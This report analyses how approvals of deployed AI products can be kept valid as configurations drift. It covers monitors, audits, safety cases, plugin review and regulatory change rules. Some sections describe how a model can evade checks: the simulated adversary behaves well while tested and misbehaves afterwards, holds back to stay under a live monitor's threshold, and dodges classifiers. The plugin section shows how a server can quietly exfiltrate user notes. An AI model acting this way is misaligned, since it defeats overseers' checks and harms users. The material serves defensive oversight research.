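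Before approval, the evaluator sees the same behaviour from the honest and dishonest parties, so both pass equally often. After approval, each use adds v − p violations on average.

A stricter test doesn't change this, because a dishonest party can meet any standard that an honest one can. The bound falls only if the evaluator rejects more honest applicants. Rejecting half of them would lower it to 25, and lowering it to zero would mean approving nobody. A stricter test also needs more trials. In one of Singh's simulated robot tasks, the normal event rate was 45%, and ruling out a rate one percentage point higher would take about 22,900 trials on average, while the evaluator had 40. Delaying approval makes no difference either if the same number of uninspected uses follows.

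Hiding the moment of approval helps only a little. Singh had a language model play the adversary and gave it only unreliable hints about whether the assessment was still running. The model's estimate of the chance that approval had already happened averaged 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards. When the hints were pure noise, the averages were 14% and 49%.

Singh also measured the harm in a simulated banking assistant. All 48 runs were approved, and Singh then continued each from the same point in two versions, one with interference and one without. The versions with interference produced 96 violations in 192 tasks, and those without produced none in 191. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now dated model, but the bound doesn't depend on which model a product uses.

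The analysis so far assumes a deliberate adversary, but most drift may be innocent, and repeated checks are much more useful against innocent drift. Suppose the provider splits the 1,000 uses into ten batches and tests the product again before each one. An adversary who sees every test coming can behave well for the test and misbehave for the next hundred uses. That yields 4.75 extra violations per batch, or 47.5 in total, the same as before, assuming that a failed test loses the adversary only one batch. The homework company has no reason to restore its strict filter for the test, so the next test would probably catch the change. If innocent changes come at random times and stay in place, and each check reliably finds them, then checking every 90 days leaves an average exposure window of 45 days.

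### Watching after the approval

To limit a deliberate adversary, the provider must be able to withdraw its approval. Singh proposes a monitor that records after each use whether a harmful event occurred. The monitor uses a reference rate of harmful events, p₀, which should be at least as high as an honest product's rate. For each of many higher rates, it calculates how many times more likely the record is under that rate than under p₀, then averages the results. When the average reaches 1/α, or 20 if α is 0.05, the product stops permanently.

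Under this rule, the chance of ever stopping an honest product is at most α over the whole deployment, however often the monitor checks, as long as the honest rate stays at or below p₀. Separate hourly tests have no such limit, so their false alarms accumulate.

The rule also limits the damage. Whatever the adversary does, and even if it can read the monitor's running score, the number of harmful events above the reference rate cannot exceed

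√(½ × H × (ln(H/α) + ε)) + 1, where ε = (1 − p₀) / (4p₀).

With H at 1,000 and both p₀ and α at 0.05, the limit is about 87. This doesn't help in the earlier example, where the adversary could cause only 47.5 extra violations without any monitor. The limit has to hold for every possible v, so it is loose when the misconduct is mild and the run is short. If v were 90%, the adversary could cause about 808 extra violations without a monitor, so a limit of 87 would be a large improvement. The limit also becomes more useful as H grows, because it increases roughly with the square root of H. Over 100,000 uses, the mild adversary could cause 4,750 extra violations without a monitor and at most about 980 with one.

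In a live trial of 48 simulated deployments, each with 24 tasks, the monitor cut the average number of violations from 12.00 to 3.81, even though the adversary knew the rule and could see the score. With a simpler monitor that checked for only one higher rate, the average was 4.71, because an adversary can settle at a rate that such a monitor does not flag.

Violations fell partly because the deployments ran fewer tasks. The monitor shut down 45 of the 48 deployments, and the average number of tasks run fell from 24.00 to 12.21. At the original rate of one violation for every two tasks, that alone would have reduced the average number of violations to about 6.1. The rest of the drop came from fewer violations per task, perhaps because the adversary held back to keep its score down. The monitor raised no alarm in 48 runs without interference. By Srivastava's formula, this shows only that false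 alarms affect fewer than about 6% of such runs, with 95% confidence.

The guarantee requires a trustworthy record of every outcome. It also covers only the number of events, so it is of little use if the first event is irreversible.

### Four activities that go by one name

Singh's monitor is one kind of continuous verification, but people also use the term for a yearly review. Srivastava separates four activities that answer different questions.

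| Activity | When it happens | What it establishes | In the homework helper's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar review | When an approval or its evidence expires | Whether both are still current | A review at the end of April could have found the new prompt and the weaker filter |
| Live monitoring | Anywhere from constantly to monthly | Whether a signal has crossed a threshold set in advance | In June, software might have flagged many more conversations as coming from children |
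| Scheduled challenge | Monthly to yearly | Whether safeguards and alarms still work under realistic failure | In May, some test requests would have got past the moderate filter |
| Reassessment after an event | After a change, an incident or a near miss | Whether particular evidence still holds | The provider could have reviewed the contract with the schools, if the company had reported it |

A provider that uses only live monitoring or only scheduled challenges can easily overestimate what it knows. If live monitoring reports no harmful answers for a month, the product may be safe, or the detector may have stopped working. The provider can distinguish these cases with a scheduled challenge, in which it sends requests that should trigger the detector and checks whether they do. But it can't learn from a challenge in May which customers will sign up in June.

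### Approvals that lapse

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that independent auditors of the companies that train the most capable models combine several of these activities, timing each check according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would review governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and releases and serious incidents as they happen, while software would monitor continuously for configuration drift.

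They also propose live certification, in which each certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how the company deploys the product. The auditor keeps a current record of those conditions, and if one changes materially, the certificate drops to a lower status until someone reviews the change. The homework helper's certificate would list the strict filter and the adult audience. When the filter changed in April, software could have marked the approval as under review the same day, without shutting the product down. This would have cut the exposure window for the filter from months to hours, but the condition about adults would still be hard to track.

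Some approvals in information security and aviation already depend on continued compliance. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems change more often than most regulated products, and that there is no agreement yet on which changes should trigger recertification.

An expiry date triggers a new review even if nobody notices a change. Under Srivastava's rules, every approval names the person who gave it and the day it ends, and it cannot outlast the evidence it relies on. The suggested maximum is 90 days for the highest-priority risks and a year for the lowest. The highest-priority risks also get a daily check of automatic signals, a weekly review by a person and a monthly retest of safeguards. If the provider had approved the homework helper for 90 days at a time, it would have had to ask about the product's users again in July at the latest, even if nobody had mentioned the schools.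 The drawback is that honest companies with unchanged products must also renew. Srivastava describes these intervals as illustrative and has not tested whether the method improves decisions.

The right interval also depends on how much checking an organisation can bear. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare four options for auditors who work inside an AI company or on its behalf:

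- Annual audits are the professional norm and the easiest to sustain. But major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a finding can be three releases old by the time of the next audit.
- Quarterly or six-monthly audits give fresher results, but they take safety and engineering staff away from their work and can cause "assurance fatigue".
- Unscheduled reviews respond to a particular problem and take six to eight weeks. One that began when the schools signed up in June would finish in late July or August.
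- Continuous audits use software to collect evidence, which saves staff from repeated requests for documents. They need specialist skills, a large initial investment and secure handling of sensitive data.

Gomez and colleagues recommend annual audits for governance, more frequent audits for the fastest-changing risks, and continuous audits for technical controls such as logging and access. A prompt or a filter setting would fit well in the last group, because it can change at any time and software can read it easily.

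### Safety cases that change with the product

An approval can lapse promptly only if someone knows which facts it relied on. The homework helper's safety case, for example, relied on a filter setting last recorded in January. Dynamic safety cases, which Cârlan and colleagues proposed in December 2024, address this by connecting claims to live measurements. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the proposal mainly has developers write arguments in a form that software can check, choose "safety performance indicators" that show whether a claim still holds, and use a management system that partly automates revisions. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the approach on a safety case about cyber risks.

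For the homework helper, the indicator could be the filter setting, which software would read every day. When the setting changed to moderate in April, the claim that the filter was strict would fail that day, and the larger claim about self-harm would lose its support. The reviewer would know which part of the argument to repair and could leave the rest alone.

Later work extends the idea. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and developed reusable templates, including one for systems that keep changing. Kelly (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, describes a method that adjusts confidence in an argument while the system is running, using a form of logic that separates uncertainty from disbelief. For example, a filter that nobody has tested since January calls for less confidence in the claim, even though no evidence counts against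 it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly proposes "continuous assurance cases", in which evidence from use can strengthen a claim as well as weaken it.

Some elements of continuous verification already exist outside chatbots. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes an automotive system called SMIRK that combines a safety case with a monitor for inputs unlike those the system was built to handle. The review also covers work in which monitoring triggers a new safety evaluation when conditions change.

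Safety engineers may find the word "dynamic" redundant, since their safety cases already cover a system's whole life. But *Clear, Compelling Arguments* warns of "paper safety", in which the document is a formality that confirms what everyone has already decided. This can still happen with live indicators if people stop asking whether an indicator measures the claim it supports. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that prompts, tools and models may change too quickly for people to maintain the argument by hand, and that AI tools may select or summarise the evidence. Reviewers would then also need to know how far to trust those tools.

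### The case against constant monitoring

The US standards agency NIST held three workshops on monitoring in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts as well as federal staff. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) combine participants' comments with a review of 87 papers. They consider monitoring necessary, but the difficulties they list are a fairly strong reason not to rely on it.

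Monitoring covers only what somebody has chosen to measure. Participants said it was often unclear what to measure, and they mentioned two well-known traps. One is the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easiest to find. A provider might monitor the homework helper's prompt because it is easy to hash, and neglect the users' ages because they are hard to establish. The other is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to meet it. If the provider suspended any product with too many flagged conversations, an integrator could rewrite its prompt to avoid triggering the classifier while the same children kept using the product.

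More data won't settle which measure to use. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy recall the dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that, by a different definition of fairness, its scores were equally accurate for both groups. The same data could support both positions. Vadlamani and colleagues therefore want auditors to specify measurable requirements and then monitor the risk of breaking them. Srivastava likewise requires the threshold to be fixed before the test. Setting the standard in advance prevents anyone from choosing a convenient one after seeing the results, but it can't show that the standard was right.

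False alarms are easier to reduce. With α at 0.05, a provider that used Singh's monitor on 1,000 honest integrators could wrongly shut down as many as 50 of them. Lowering α to 0.001 reduces that to one. In the example with 100,000 uses, the limit on extra violations would rise from about 980 to about 1,080, which seems a small increase. But lowering α works only if the honest rate stays below the reference rate. Around exam time, anxious students might ask the homework helper more questions that lead to borderline answers, and the monitor could stop a product whose configuration hadn't changed.

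The monitor also depends on identifying which answers were harmful. Singh's simulations could score this directly, but a provider would have to rely on a classifier. Llama Guard 3 missed nearly half of the unsafe content in Jin and colleagues' test. With a classifier like that, Singh's limit would apply only to the violations it detected, and the true number could be nearly twice that limit.

Monitoring conversations also raises privacy problems. Rao and colleagues note that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Workshop participants wanted to know, for example, whether a system's users were children or doctors, because the stakes differ, but this is hard to find out without collecting identifying information.

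The provider can detect much configuration drift without reading any conversations, by checking hashes, filter settings and the number of accounts, which reveal little about individual users. To check whether the audience has changed, the integrator could run a classifier on its own servers and send the provider only the weekly share of conversations that seem to involve children. That protects the students better, but the provider depends on the integrator to run the classifier properly and report the result honestly.

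Detection also helps little if nobody acts on it. Srivastava calculates the share of failures that a monitoring system stops as d × t × c, where d is the chance of detecting a failure, t the chance that someone then responds in time, and c the chance that a timely response contains it. If these are 90%, 80% and 80%, the system stops about 58% of failures. If an alert arrives on Friday evening and nobody reads it until Monday, t may be close to zero, and a better detector would make almost no difference.

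The remaining objection is that monitoring can make people too confident. One workshop participant warned that organisations without enough AI experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence". Gomez and colleagues also point out that the tools used for continuous auditing need oversight themselves, which creates a regress.

Two of the proposals try to state what their checks would miss. If nobody monitors a risk, Srivastava's method counts it as unresolved and never treats the lack of reported problems as evidence of safety. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit and state what each cannot detect. At the second level, auditors confirm that the model they examined is the one in use, which rules out some configuration drift, but they could still miss sophisticated fraud or a problem in a system they didn't sample. The third level uses monitoring over several years and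 assumes that the monitoring works as intended. Brundage and colleagues consider that level very difficult to reach today.

Planting known failures gives a provider some evidence about its own monitor, although it doesn't end the regress of checks needing further checks. It also shows how much testing a monitor needs before anyone should rely on it. In an invented example from Srivastava, a company runs ten drills on a customer-service agent and staff intervene in time in all ten, but the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate still extends down to 69%.

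## Which changes should trigger a new check?

Suppose the homework company finds a spelling mistake in its approved system prompt. If every edit cancels the approval, the company has to leave the mistake in place until a reviewer approves the correction. If only material changes cancel it, the company can correct the mistake at once, but someone, usually the developer who wants to make the change, has to decide that the edit is harmless before anyone has reviewed it.

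Both rules can fail even when companies are honest. Under the strict rule, a company that edits its prompt every week and waits two weeks for each review always has a couple of edits waiting. It will be tempted to save them up for one large review or to stop reporting the small ones. Under the looser rule, the developer who lowered the homework helper's filter in April would probably have reported nothing, because they saw the change as only a fix.

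Existing schemes handle this differently, and they differ most in who makes the judgement and when.

### OpenAI's plugin directory

OpenAI moved from a strict rule to a looser one within a year. It runs a directory of add-ons for ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. It first called them apps, then folded them into plugins around 9 July 2026, according to *In ChatGPT Codex merge OpenAI combines apps and plugins*, a blog post by the software vendor Alpic. Many plugins connect ChatGPT to an MCP server that the plugin's developer runs. These developers supply tools for OpenAI's product instead of building products on its model, but OpenAI still has to approve something that another company can change.

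OpenAI opened app submissions for ChatGPT on 17 December 2025 (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*). In the forum thread *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*, a developer quoted the original rule that, after publication, "tool names, signatures, and descriptions are locked for safety". A tool's signature lists the inputs it accepts. To change any of these, developers had to submit a new version, wait for approval and publish it.

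The lock covered each tool's listing but not the code that ran it. A reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission* explained that OpenAI stored a copy of the tool list when a developer submitted a version, but every call went to the developer's live server. This created a problem for the developer who had started the thread. Upgrading the server before the review would put the new version into use without approval, while waiting would mean that reviewers tested the old version against a description of the new one. The usual workaround was to add new tools and keep the old ones running for another two or three versions. Another developer in the thread waited about two weeks for a review.

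OpenAI's support staff made no exception for small edits. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez described changing one tool description after approval and finding that ChatGPT still used the old one. Support staff replied that this was expected and that the change needed a new draft, scan and review. In *Questions About MCP Server Changes and ChatGPT App Re-submission*, support told a developer that even behind-the-scenes server changes needed a new version, although OpenAI had no lock that could enforce this.

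OpenAI relaxed the rule in stages. By 25 May 2026, it had stopped requiring a new submission for changes to widgets, the small visual panels an app displays in a chat, according to OpenAI's *Widget updates no longer require an update submission*. On 19 August, OpenAI's *Submit plugins* still required a newly reviewed version for any change to the stored tool descriptions. By 5 November, OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* described a different system. The switch probably came after 8 September, when OpenAI's instructions for developers moving from a rival product still described the old submission form. A closer date is hard to find because OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* had no entry for the switch on 27 October.

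The new system works like this:

1. Every day, OpenAI fetches the list of tools from each published plugin's server and compares it with the definitions in use. These include each tool's description, its inputs and labels such as "read-only".
2. If a tool has disappeared, OpenAI removes it from the plugin immediately.
3. If a tool is new, users can't reach it until it passes automated checks.
4. If a tool has changed, ChatGPT keeps using the old definition until the new one passes. When the checks flag a problem, OpenAI holds the update, and the developer can fix it and ask for another scan or appeal to the review team.

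OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* gives the example of a note-taking plugin whose developer adds a tool for creating notes, lets the search tool accept a folder name, and deletes the tool for archiving. The archive tool is removed at the next scan. If the new tool passes but the search update doesn't, users can create notes but keep the old version of the search tool. A check that doesn't finish never counts as a pass, even if it has found nothing wrong.

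The daily scan covers only some parts of a plugin:

| What the developer changes | What has to happen first |
|---|---|
| A tool's description, inputs or labels | Automated checks |
| The directory listing, or the written instructions packaged with the plugin | A new upload and a new review |
| The host name of the server | Review of an entirely new plugin |
| The server's code, or the data it returns | Nothing, if the published definition still fits |

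Under this scheme, the part of the plugin that changed determines whether software, people, or nobody reviews the edit, so nobody has to decide whether a particular edit is material. For example, a spelling correction in a tool description can go live after the next successful scan. The rule about host names also covers servers that move to a different host unannounced, as some in the census of MCP servers had done.

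### The half that nobody scans

The last row of the table leaves a gap, which OpenAI acknowledges: "Server changes take effect before a scan can discover or approve them." A later scan may also miss them, because OpenAI keeps each tool's definition but has no copy of the program behind it.

For example, the developer of a plugin with a read-only tool called search_notes could alter the server so that each search also sends the user's notes to an advertiser. The tool's name, description, inputs and read-only label would stay the same, so the daily comparison would find no difference. Cursor's flaw was tying approval to a configuration's name instead of its contents. OpenAI ties approval to a description, which is much better than a name, but the program can still change while the description stays the same.

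OpenAI has other ways to find out. Before first publishing a plugin with an MCP server, a developer must supply five test cases in which the plugin should act, three in which it shouldn't, and a test account that must stay available for later reviews. OpenAI also investigates reports from users. It could run a simple output test of the live server by repeating the eight cases every day, although it doesn't promise this in the instructions. The test would catch a tool that had stopped working properly, but probably not one that did its job and also copied the notes elsewhere.

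Holding an update for review can also create a mismatch. While OpenAI holds a new description, the model reads the old one but calls the new server. OpenAI therefore tells developers to keep their servers compatible with the definition in use, and to reverse a change that breaks compatibility instead of waiting for the review.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU AI Act starts from the effect of a change instead of the component. Its heaviest duties fall on high-risk systems, a category that includes certain uses in hiring, education and medicine. Before selling such a system, a company must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets requirements on matters such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight. A later change calls for a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification", which the Act defines in a way that amounts to

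substantial = not planned in the first assessment, and (affects compliance or alters the intended purpose).

Under the first condition, if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the company set out in advance in its technical documentation don't count as substantial.

CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, considers several cases in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). In one, a retailer buys a tool that a vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. If the original assessment didn't anticipate these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification.

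The answer is much less clear when the retailer makes only one change. It might use the tool for every job it advertises, retrain it on the last twelve months of applications, or use a vendor-provided setting to lower the score needed for the shortlist. Lowering the score, like turning down the homework helper's filter, leaves the code and training data the same but may change the risk. CERRE also points out that companies can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad one means fewer reassessments later, though it presumably takes more work at the start.

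A change of purpose can trigger the Act's duties even if the software stays the same. CERRE gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose chatbot to build a tool for filtering job applicants. The tool is high-risk even though the chatbot wasn't, so the company takes on the duties of a high-risk system's maker. It is uncertain whether the rule applies if HR staff only use the same chatbot to summarise CVs.

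The homework helper could become high-risk in June. Explaining coursework to adults is probably not a high-risk use, but evaluating what pupils have learned is on the Act's list. If the schools' contract offers automatic marking, the homework company would need a conformity assessment. If the contract doesn't cover marking but a school uses the product for it anyway, the duties may fall on the school. Having children as users wouldn't by itself make the product high-risk. However, the Act requires the maker of a high-risk product to consider whether it could harm people under 18, so adding children could affect compliance.

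The company makes most of these judgements itself. datalawgy explains in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that a system's maker decides whether the system is high-risk, under the supervision of national authorities. In most of the listed fields, including education, the maker can also do its own conformity assessment. A regulator can disagree, but usually only after the change has gone live.

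These duties don't yet apply to education products. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. In June the European Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* notes that products already on the market by a cut-off date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A large enough redesign would therefore bring an older product under the rules for the first time.

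### Changes approved before anyone makes them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a way to settle the question earlier. Since December 2022, the law has let the maker of a medical device submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's guidance on AI devices recommends that the plan contain three things:

- a description of the changes that the maker expects to make;
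- the method for developing and testing each change, including the results it must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the changes might affect one another.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the method. Any other change falls under the ordinary rule, which for most devices requires a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in the intended use. The maker decides first whether a change meets that description, and records its reasons in case an inspector asks.

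The homework helper's provider could use the same kind of plan, even though the helper isn't a medical device. In January, the provider and the developer might agree that the filter can move from strict to moderate for biology and history questions if it still blocks at least 990 of 1,000 harmful test requests and every user is an adult. The developer could then lower the filter in April, run the test and carry on if the filter passed. Both companies would have discussed the risk while nobody was under pressure to ship, and the developer would have a number to meet instead of a word like "material" to interpret. The adults-only condition would have mattered most, because it would have ended the permission for a moderate filter when schools started using the helper.

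A plan that lists changes in advance can only cover the ones people foresee. A plan that tries to cover everything becomes vague, and the FDA recommends limiting the plan to specific changes that the maker can test.

A planned change can also disrupt systems the plan doesn't cover. In CERRE's hospital case, one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk. A second uses that score to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to trigger alarms on the ward. The first system's maker recalibrates it on newer patients, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate. The other two now receive scores on a scale that nobody tested them with, and the alarms may get worse although no one has altered either system. The homework helper similarly depends on its provider's model, so a plan for the prompt and filter would need to cover what happens when that model changes.

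### A number that stands for the approval

Many countries, including Japan and the members of the EU, use UN Regulation No. 156 to regulate the software updates that cars receive after leaving the factory. Before a manufacturer can sell a model of car, it needs type approval, which is an authority's confirmation that the model meets the rules. The regulation links this approval to the software with an identification number called the RXSWIN. A car can have several RXSWINs, each for a different set of rules, such as those on braking or steering.

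Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects anything the type approval relies on, and whether it adds or enables functions the car didn't have when it was approved. If the approval might be affected, the manufacturer goes to the authority, which decides whether to extend the approval or require a new one. The RXSWIN changes only if the approval is extended or a new one is required, so an update to the music player doesn't change it.

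A hash shows whether the contents have changed, whereas an unchanged RXSWIN means that somebody has judged the approval still valid. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port, but the number doesn't prove that the right software is installed. The regulation therefore requires a register of the software versions that belong to each number, with data for verifying their integrity, which can be hashes. An AI provider could combine the two by giving each approval a number and a list of accepted hashes. Correcting a spelling mistake would add a hash to the list, but loosening the filter would require a new number.

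Someone at the manufacturer still has to decide which updates need a new check. The regulation requires the authority to examine the manufacturer's process for making that decision, so the authority doesn't have to review every update itself. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years.

New York City requires a yearly audit of AI hiring tools for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, whether or not the tool has changed. Even a large edit doesn't trigger a new audit, so no one has to judge which changes are big enough to need one.

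### Three edits to the homework helper

The table applies each rule to three edits the company might make: rewording the helper's greeting, loosening its filter, or opening it to children. The last four rows treat the helper as if it were, in turn, a high-risk system, a medical device, a car and a hiring tool.

| Rule | Reworded greeting | Loosened filter | Opening to children |
|---|---|---|---|
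| OpenAI's plugin directory | Review if the greeting is in the uploaded package, otherwise none | None if the filter runs on the company's server | None, since no tool definition changes |
| EU AI Act | None | New assessment if nobody planned the change and it affects compliance | New assessment if the first one covered only adults |
| FDA | None, though the company records its reasons | None within an authorised plan, otherwise probably a new submission | Almost certainly a new submission |
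| UN Regulation No. 156 | None, and the number stays the same | The authority decides if the approval relied on the filter | None, since no software changes |
| New York City | None until the yearly audit | None until the yearly audit | None until the yearly audit |

All five rules let the company reword a greeting fairly easily, so the fear that every typo fix will require a full review seems exaggerated, at least for rules that have had some use in practice. The rules differ on changes to the filter. Under the directory's rule, the result depends on where the filter runs, which has little to do with how dangerous the change is.

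Only the EU and FDA rules treat children starting to use a product as a reason for a prompt review, because they tie approval to a purpose and a group of people as well as to the software. But both sets of rules depend on the company to recognise that its audience has changed and to act on it. The homework company's sales team, for example, would have to know that a contract with a school is a reason for a review.

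A provider could combine parts of each rule. It could list the facts its approval relied on (for the homework helper, the narrow prompt, the strict filter and the adult audience) and require a new check before any of them changes. It could also agree in advance on a few changes that the company may make after passing a stated test. The company could make any other change freely, as long as it kept a record. The live certification that Brundage and colleagues propose would build on such a list. The company would still have to classify its edits, but checking them against three named facts is much easier than deciding whether they are "material".

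### Approvals that expire

An expiry date catches some changes that the company misclassifies, but someone has to choose the date. Fixed periods, such as New York City's year or Srivastava's 90 days, are the same for a product that has barely changed since its approval and one drifting quickly towards a limit.

*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, August 2026) calculates a separate lifetime for each approval. It studies self-adaptive systems, which adjust themselves while running. For example, a sensor network may change its radio settings when interference gets worse. In the design it considers, a language model approves or rejects each adjustment before it takes effect. The network keeps changing while the model produces its answer, which opens a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

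They measure this delay in control steps, the intervals at which the system updates itself. If an approval takes 2 seconds and a step lasts a quarter of a second, the approval is eight steps old when the system uses it. Their rule estimates how many steps an approval will last:

horizon = distance from the limit / recent rate of change.

Suppose the network may lose at most 10% of its data packets and is now losing 6%. If the loss rate has recently moved by about 0.4 percentage points per step, the horizon is 4 / 0.4 = 10 steps, so an approval that is eight steps old is still valid. If it has moved by 1 point per step, the horizon is 4 steps, so the system rejects the same approval and does something safer. (These figures are invented, apart from the 10% limit.) The rate is a running average that gives the latest change a weight of 0.1 and the previous average a weight of 0.9. A minimum rate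 and a maximum horizon prevent a briefly stable system from receiving an approval that never expires.

Shraga and colleagues tested the rule on five simulators. A fixed checking program decided whether each proposed action was acceptable at the time and whether it would still be acceptable eight steps later. The table gives the share of initially correct approvals that were no longer correct by then.

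| Simulated system | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor network | 24.0% | 0% |
| Cloud-computing tuner | 24.7% | 0% |
| Self-repairing online marketplace | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| Vision system that switches models | 6.8% | 0% |
| Job dispatcher | 3.4% | 0.6% |

The rule therefore cut the range from 3.4–24.7% to 0–1.8%. But these percentages count only the actions that each method let through, so a method that rejected nearly everything would also score well. The rule did not lower the sensor network's average performance score, which was −960 both with the rule and without any expiry (closer to zero is better). When every approval expired at the same fixed age, the score fell to −1,200. A version that considered only the distance from the limit also prevented every bad approval, but its score was −1,050.

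The poor result for the fixed deadline is relevant to anyone who plans to give every integrator the same 90 days. It comes from one simulator, though, and the researchers didn't measure this trade-off in the other four.

The main test also used the checking program instead of a language model to supply the approvals, so that a model's mistakes wouldn't be confused with approvals that went out of date. In a separate test on the sensor network, four language models gave the approvals, and between 11.5% and 36.8% of what they approved was unacceptable eight steps later. Some of those approvals were probably wrong from the start. Nobody has yet tested the rule and a language model together.

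The rule applies to configuration reviews only by analogy. Shraga and colleagues tested it on simulated control systems, where each approval lasts for a few steps, while a deployment approval may last for months. The rule also needs a number with a limit, which a prompt doesn't have. One such number might be the share of the homework helper's conversations that a classifier flags as coming from children. Suppose the provider sets the limit at 10%, and the current share is 5% and has been moving by about 0.1 percentage points a week. The share is 5 points below the limit, so the horizon is 5 / 0.1 = 50 weeks. If the share rises to 7% and is moving by half a point a week, the horizon falls to six weeks, and the next review comes much sooner.

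The rule works badly for sudden changes, as Shraga and colleagues acknowledge. An approval issued the week before the schools joined could have had 50 weeks left, and the flagged share might then have jumped from 5% to more than 20% within days. A filter can also be switched from strict to moderate without warning, in one click. An expiry date is best suited to slow drift, and it would need a second rule under which a contract with a school, or a change to the filter, ends the approval at once.

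Shraga and colleagues also want each approval to state what happens when it expires, since doing nothing isn't always safe. Rather than cutting off the homework helper, it might be better to return to January's prompt and the strict filter until somebody has reviewed the new version, if one of the two companies has kept a working copy.

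## What would re-verification cost providers and integrators?

More frequent checks leave less time for changes to go unnoticed, but each one costs money. Neither AI providers nor integrators seem to publish what they spend on configuration reviews. The nearest figures come from other schemes in which a company has to keep proving that it meets someone else's conditions.

### The costs on each side

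| Who pays | For what | What makes it expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Reviewers | Many integrators, short intervals, and changes that need a person's judgement |
| Provider | Test runs | Long lists of questions, though the simplest statistical tests cost less than a cent |
| Provider | Logging | Keeping other companies' confidential data secure |
| Provider | Disputes | Rejections and suspensions that integrators contest |
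| Provider | Lost customers | Rivals that ask for less |
| Integrator | Evidence | Staff time and outside advisers |
| Integrator | Delayed releases | Long queues for review |
| Integrator | Frozen prompts | Known faults that stay in the product until a reviewer approves the correction |
| Integrator | Disclosure of trade secrets | Reviewers who need to see code, customer lists or the design of safeguards |

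Some of these costs never appear on an invoice. For instance, a provider that suspends the homework helper by mistake may spend a week arguing with the company while students go without the product. Brundage and colleagues want audited companies to have a chance to correct factual errors before a finding becomes final, and arbitration for any remaining disputes. Both steps seem fair, but they add staff time to each check.

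Trade secrets are a smaller problem for the system prompt, which the provider already receives with every request, than for the filter's code or the list of customers. Gomez and colleagues point out that documents describing how safeguards work could help an attacker get round them, so an integrator has a safety reason as well as a commercial one to limit who reads those documents.

### What similar checks cost elsewhere

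The closest parallel is Google's scheme for outside apps that read or change people's Gmail messages. These apps need "restricted scopes", which are permissions to use especially sensitive data. Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives expected review times of two to three business days for an app's name and branding, ten business days for sensitive permissions and six weeks for restricted ones. Apps with restricted permissions also need a security assessment, and Google's *Annual Recertification* requires a complete new one every 12 months, even if the developer has changed nothing.

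The developer pays an independent assessor, and Google takes no fee. In 2019, when the rule was new, Google told developers to expect to pay $15,000 to $75,000 or more, whether or not the app passed, according to MediaPost's *Google's Demand For Costly Security Assessments Hurting Small Developers*. Switch Labs, a software company, now lists a lighter, middle-tier scan at $540 per app. One of the labs on its list doesn't publish a price for the most thorough tier.

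At the 2019 prices, some developers thought about leaving. The maker of Leave Me Alone, an email app, told The Register (2019) that his firm might have to support only rival services such as Outlook, "abandoning a large portion of our users". An AI provider could likewise lose customers, who might well move to a provider that checks less.

The most detailed estimates come from the US Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), which makes contractors prove that they protect sensitive government information. For a small firm at the middle level, which has 110 security requirements, the department expects an outside assessment to cost $101,752. The firm repeats the assessment every three years. In each of the two years between assessments, it pays $1,459 for a manager to affirm that it still complies, which brings the three-year total to $104,670.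 These estimates exclude the cost of meeting the security requirements.

Only $31,234 of the $101,752 goes to the assessor. Nearly all the rest pays for the firm's own managers and IT advisers to prepare for and take part in the assessment. Some firms at this level may assess themselves instead, for $34,277, about a third of the cost.

The scheme also protects trade secrets cheaply. The contractor keeps its own documents for six years, and the assessor uploads only a list of their names and hashes to the government's system. In a later dispute, the hashes show whether the contractor has altered the evidence. By contrast, the most thorough assessments for Google require read-only access to the developer's cloud system. A developer who can't allow that can share a screen or invite the assessor in, but screen-sharing takes longer and costs more.

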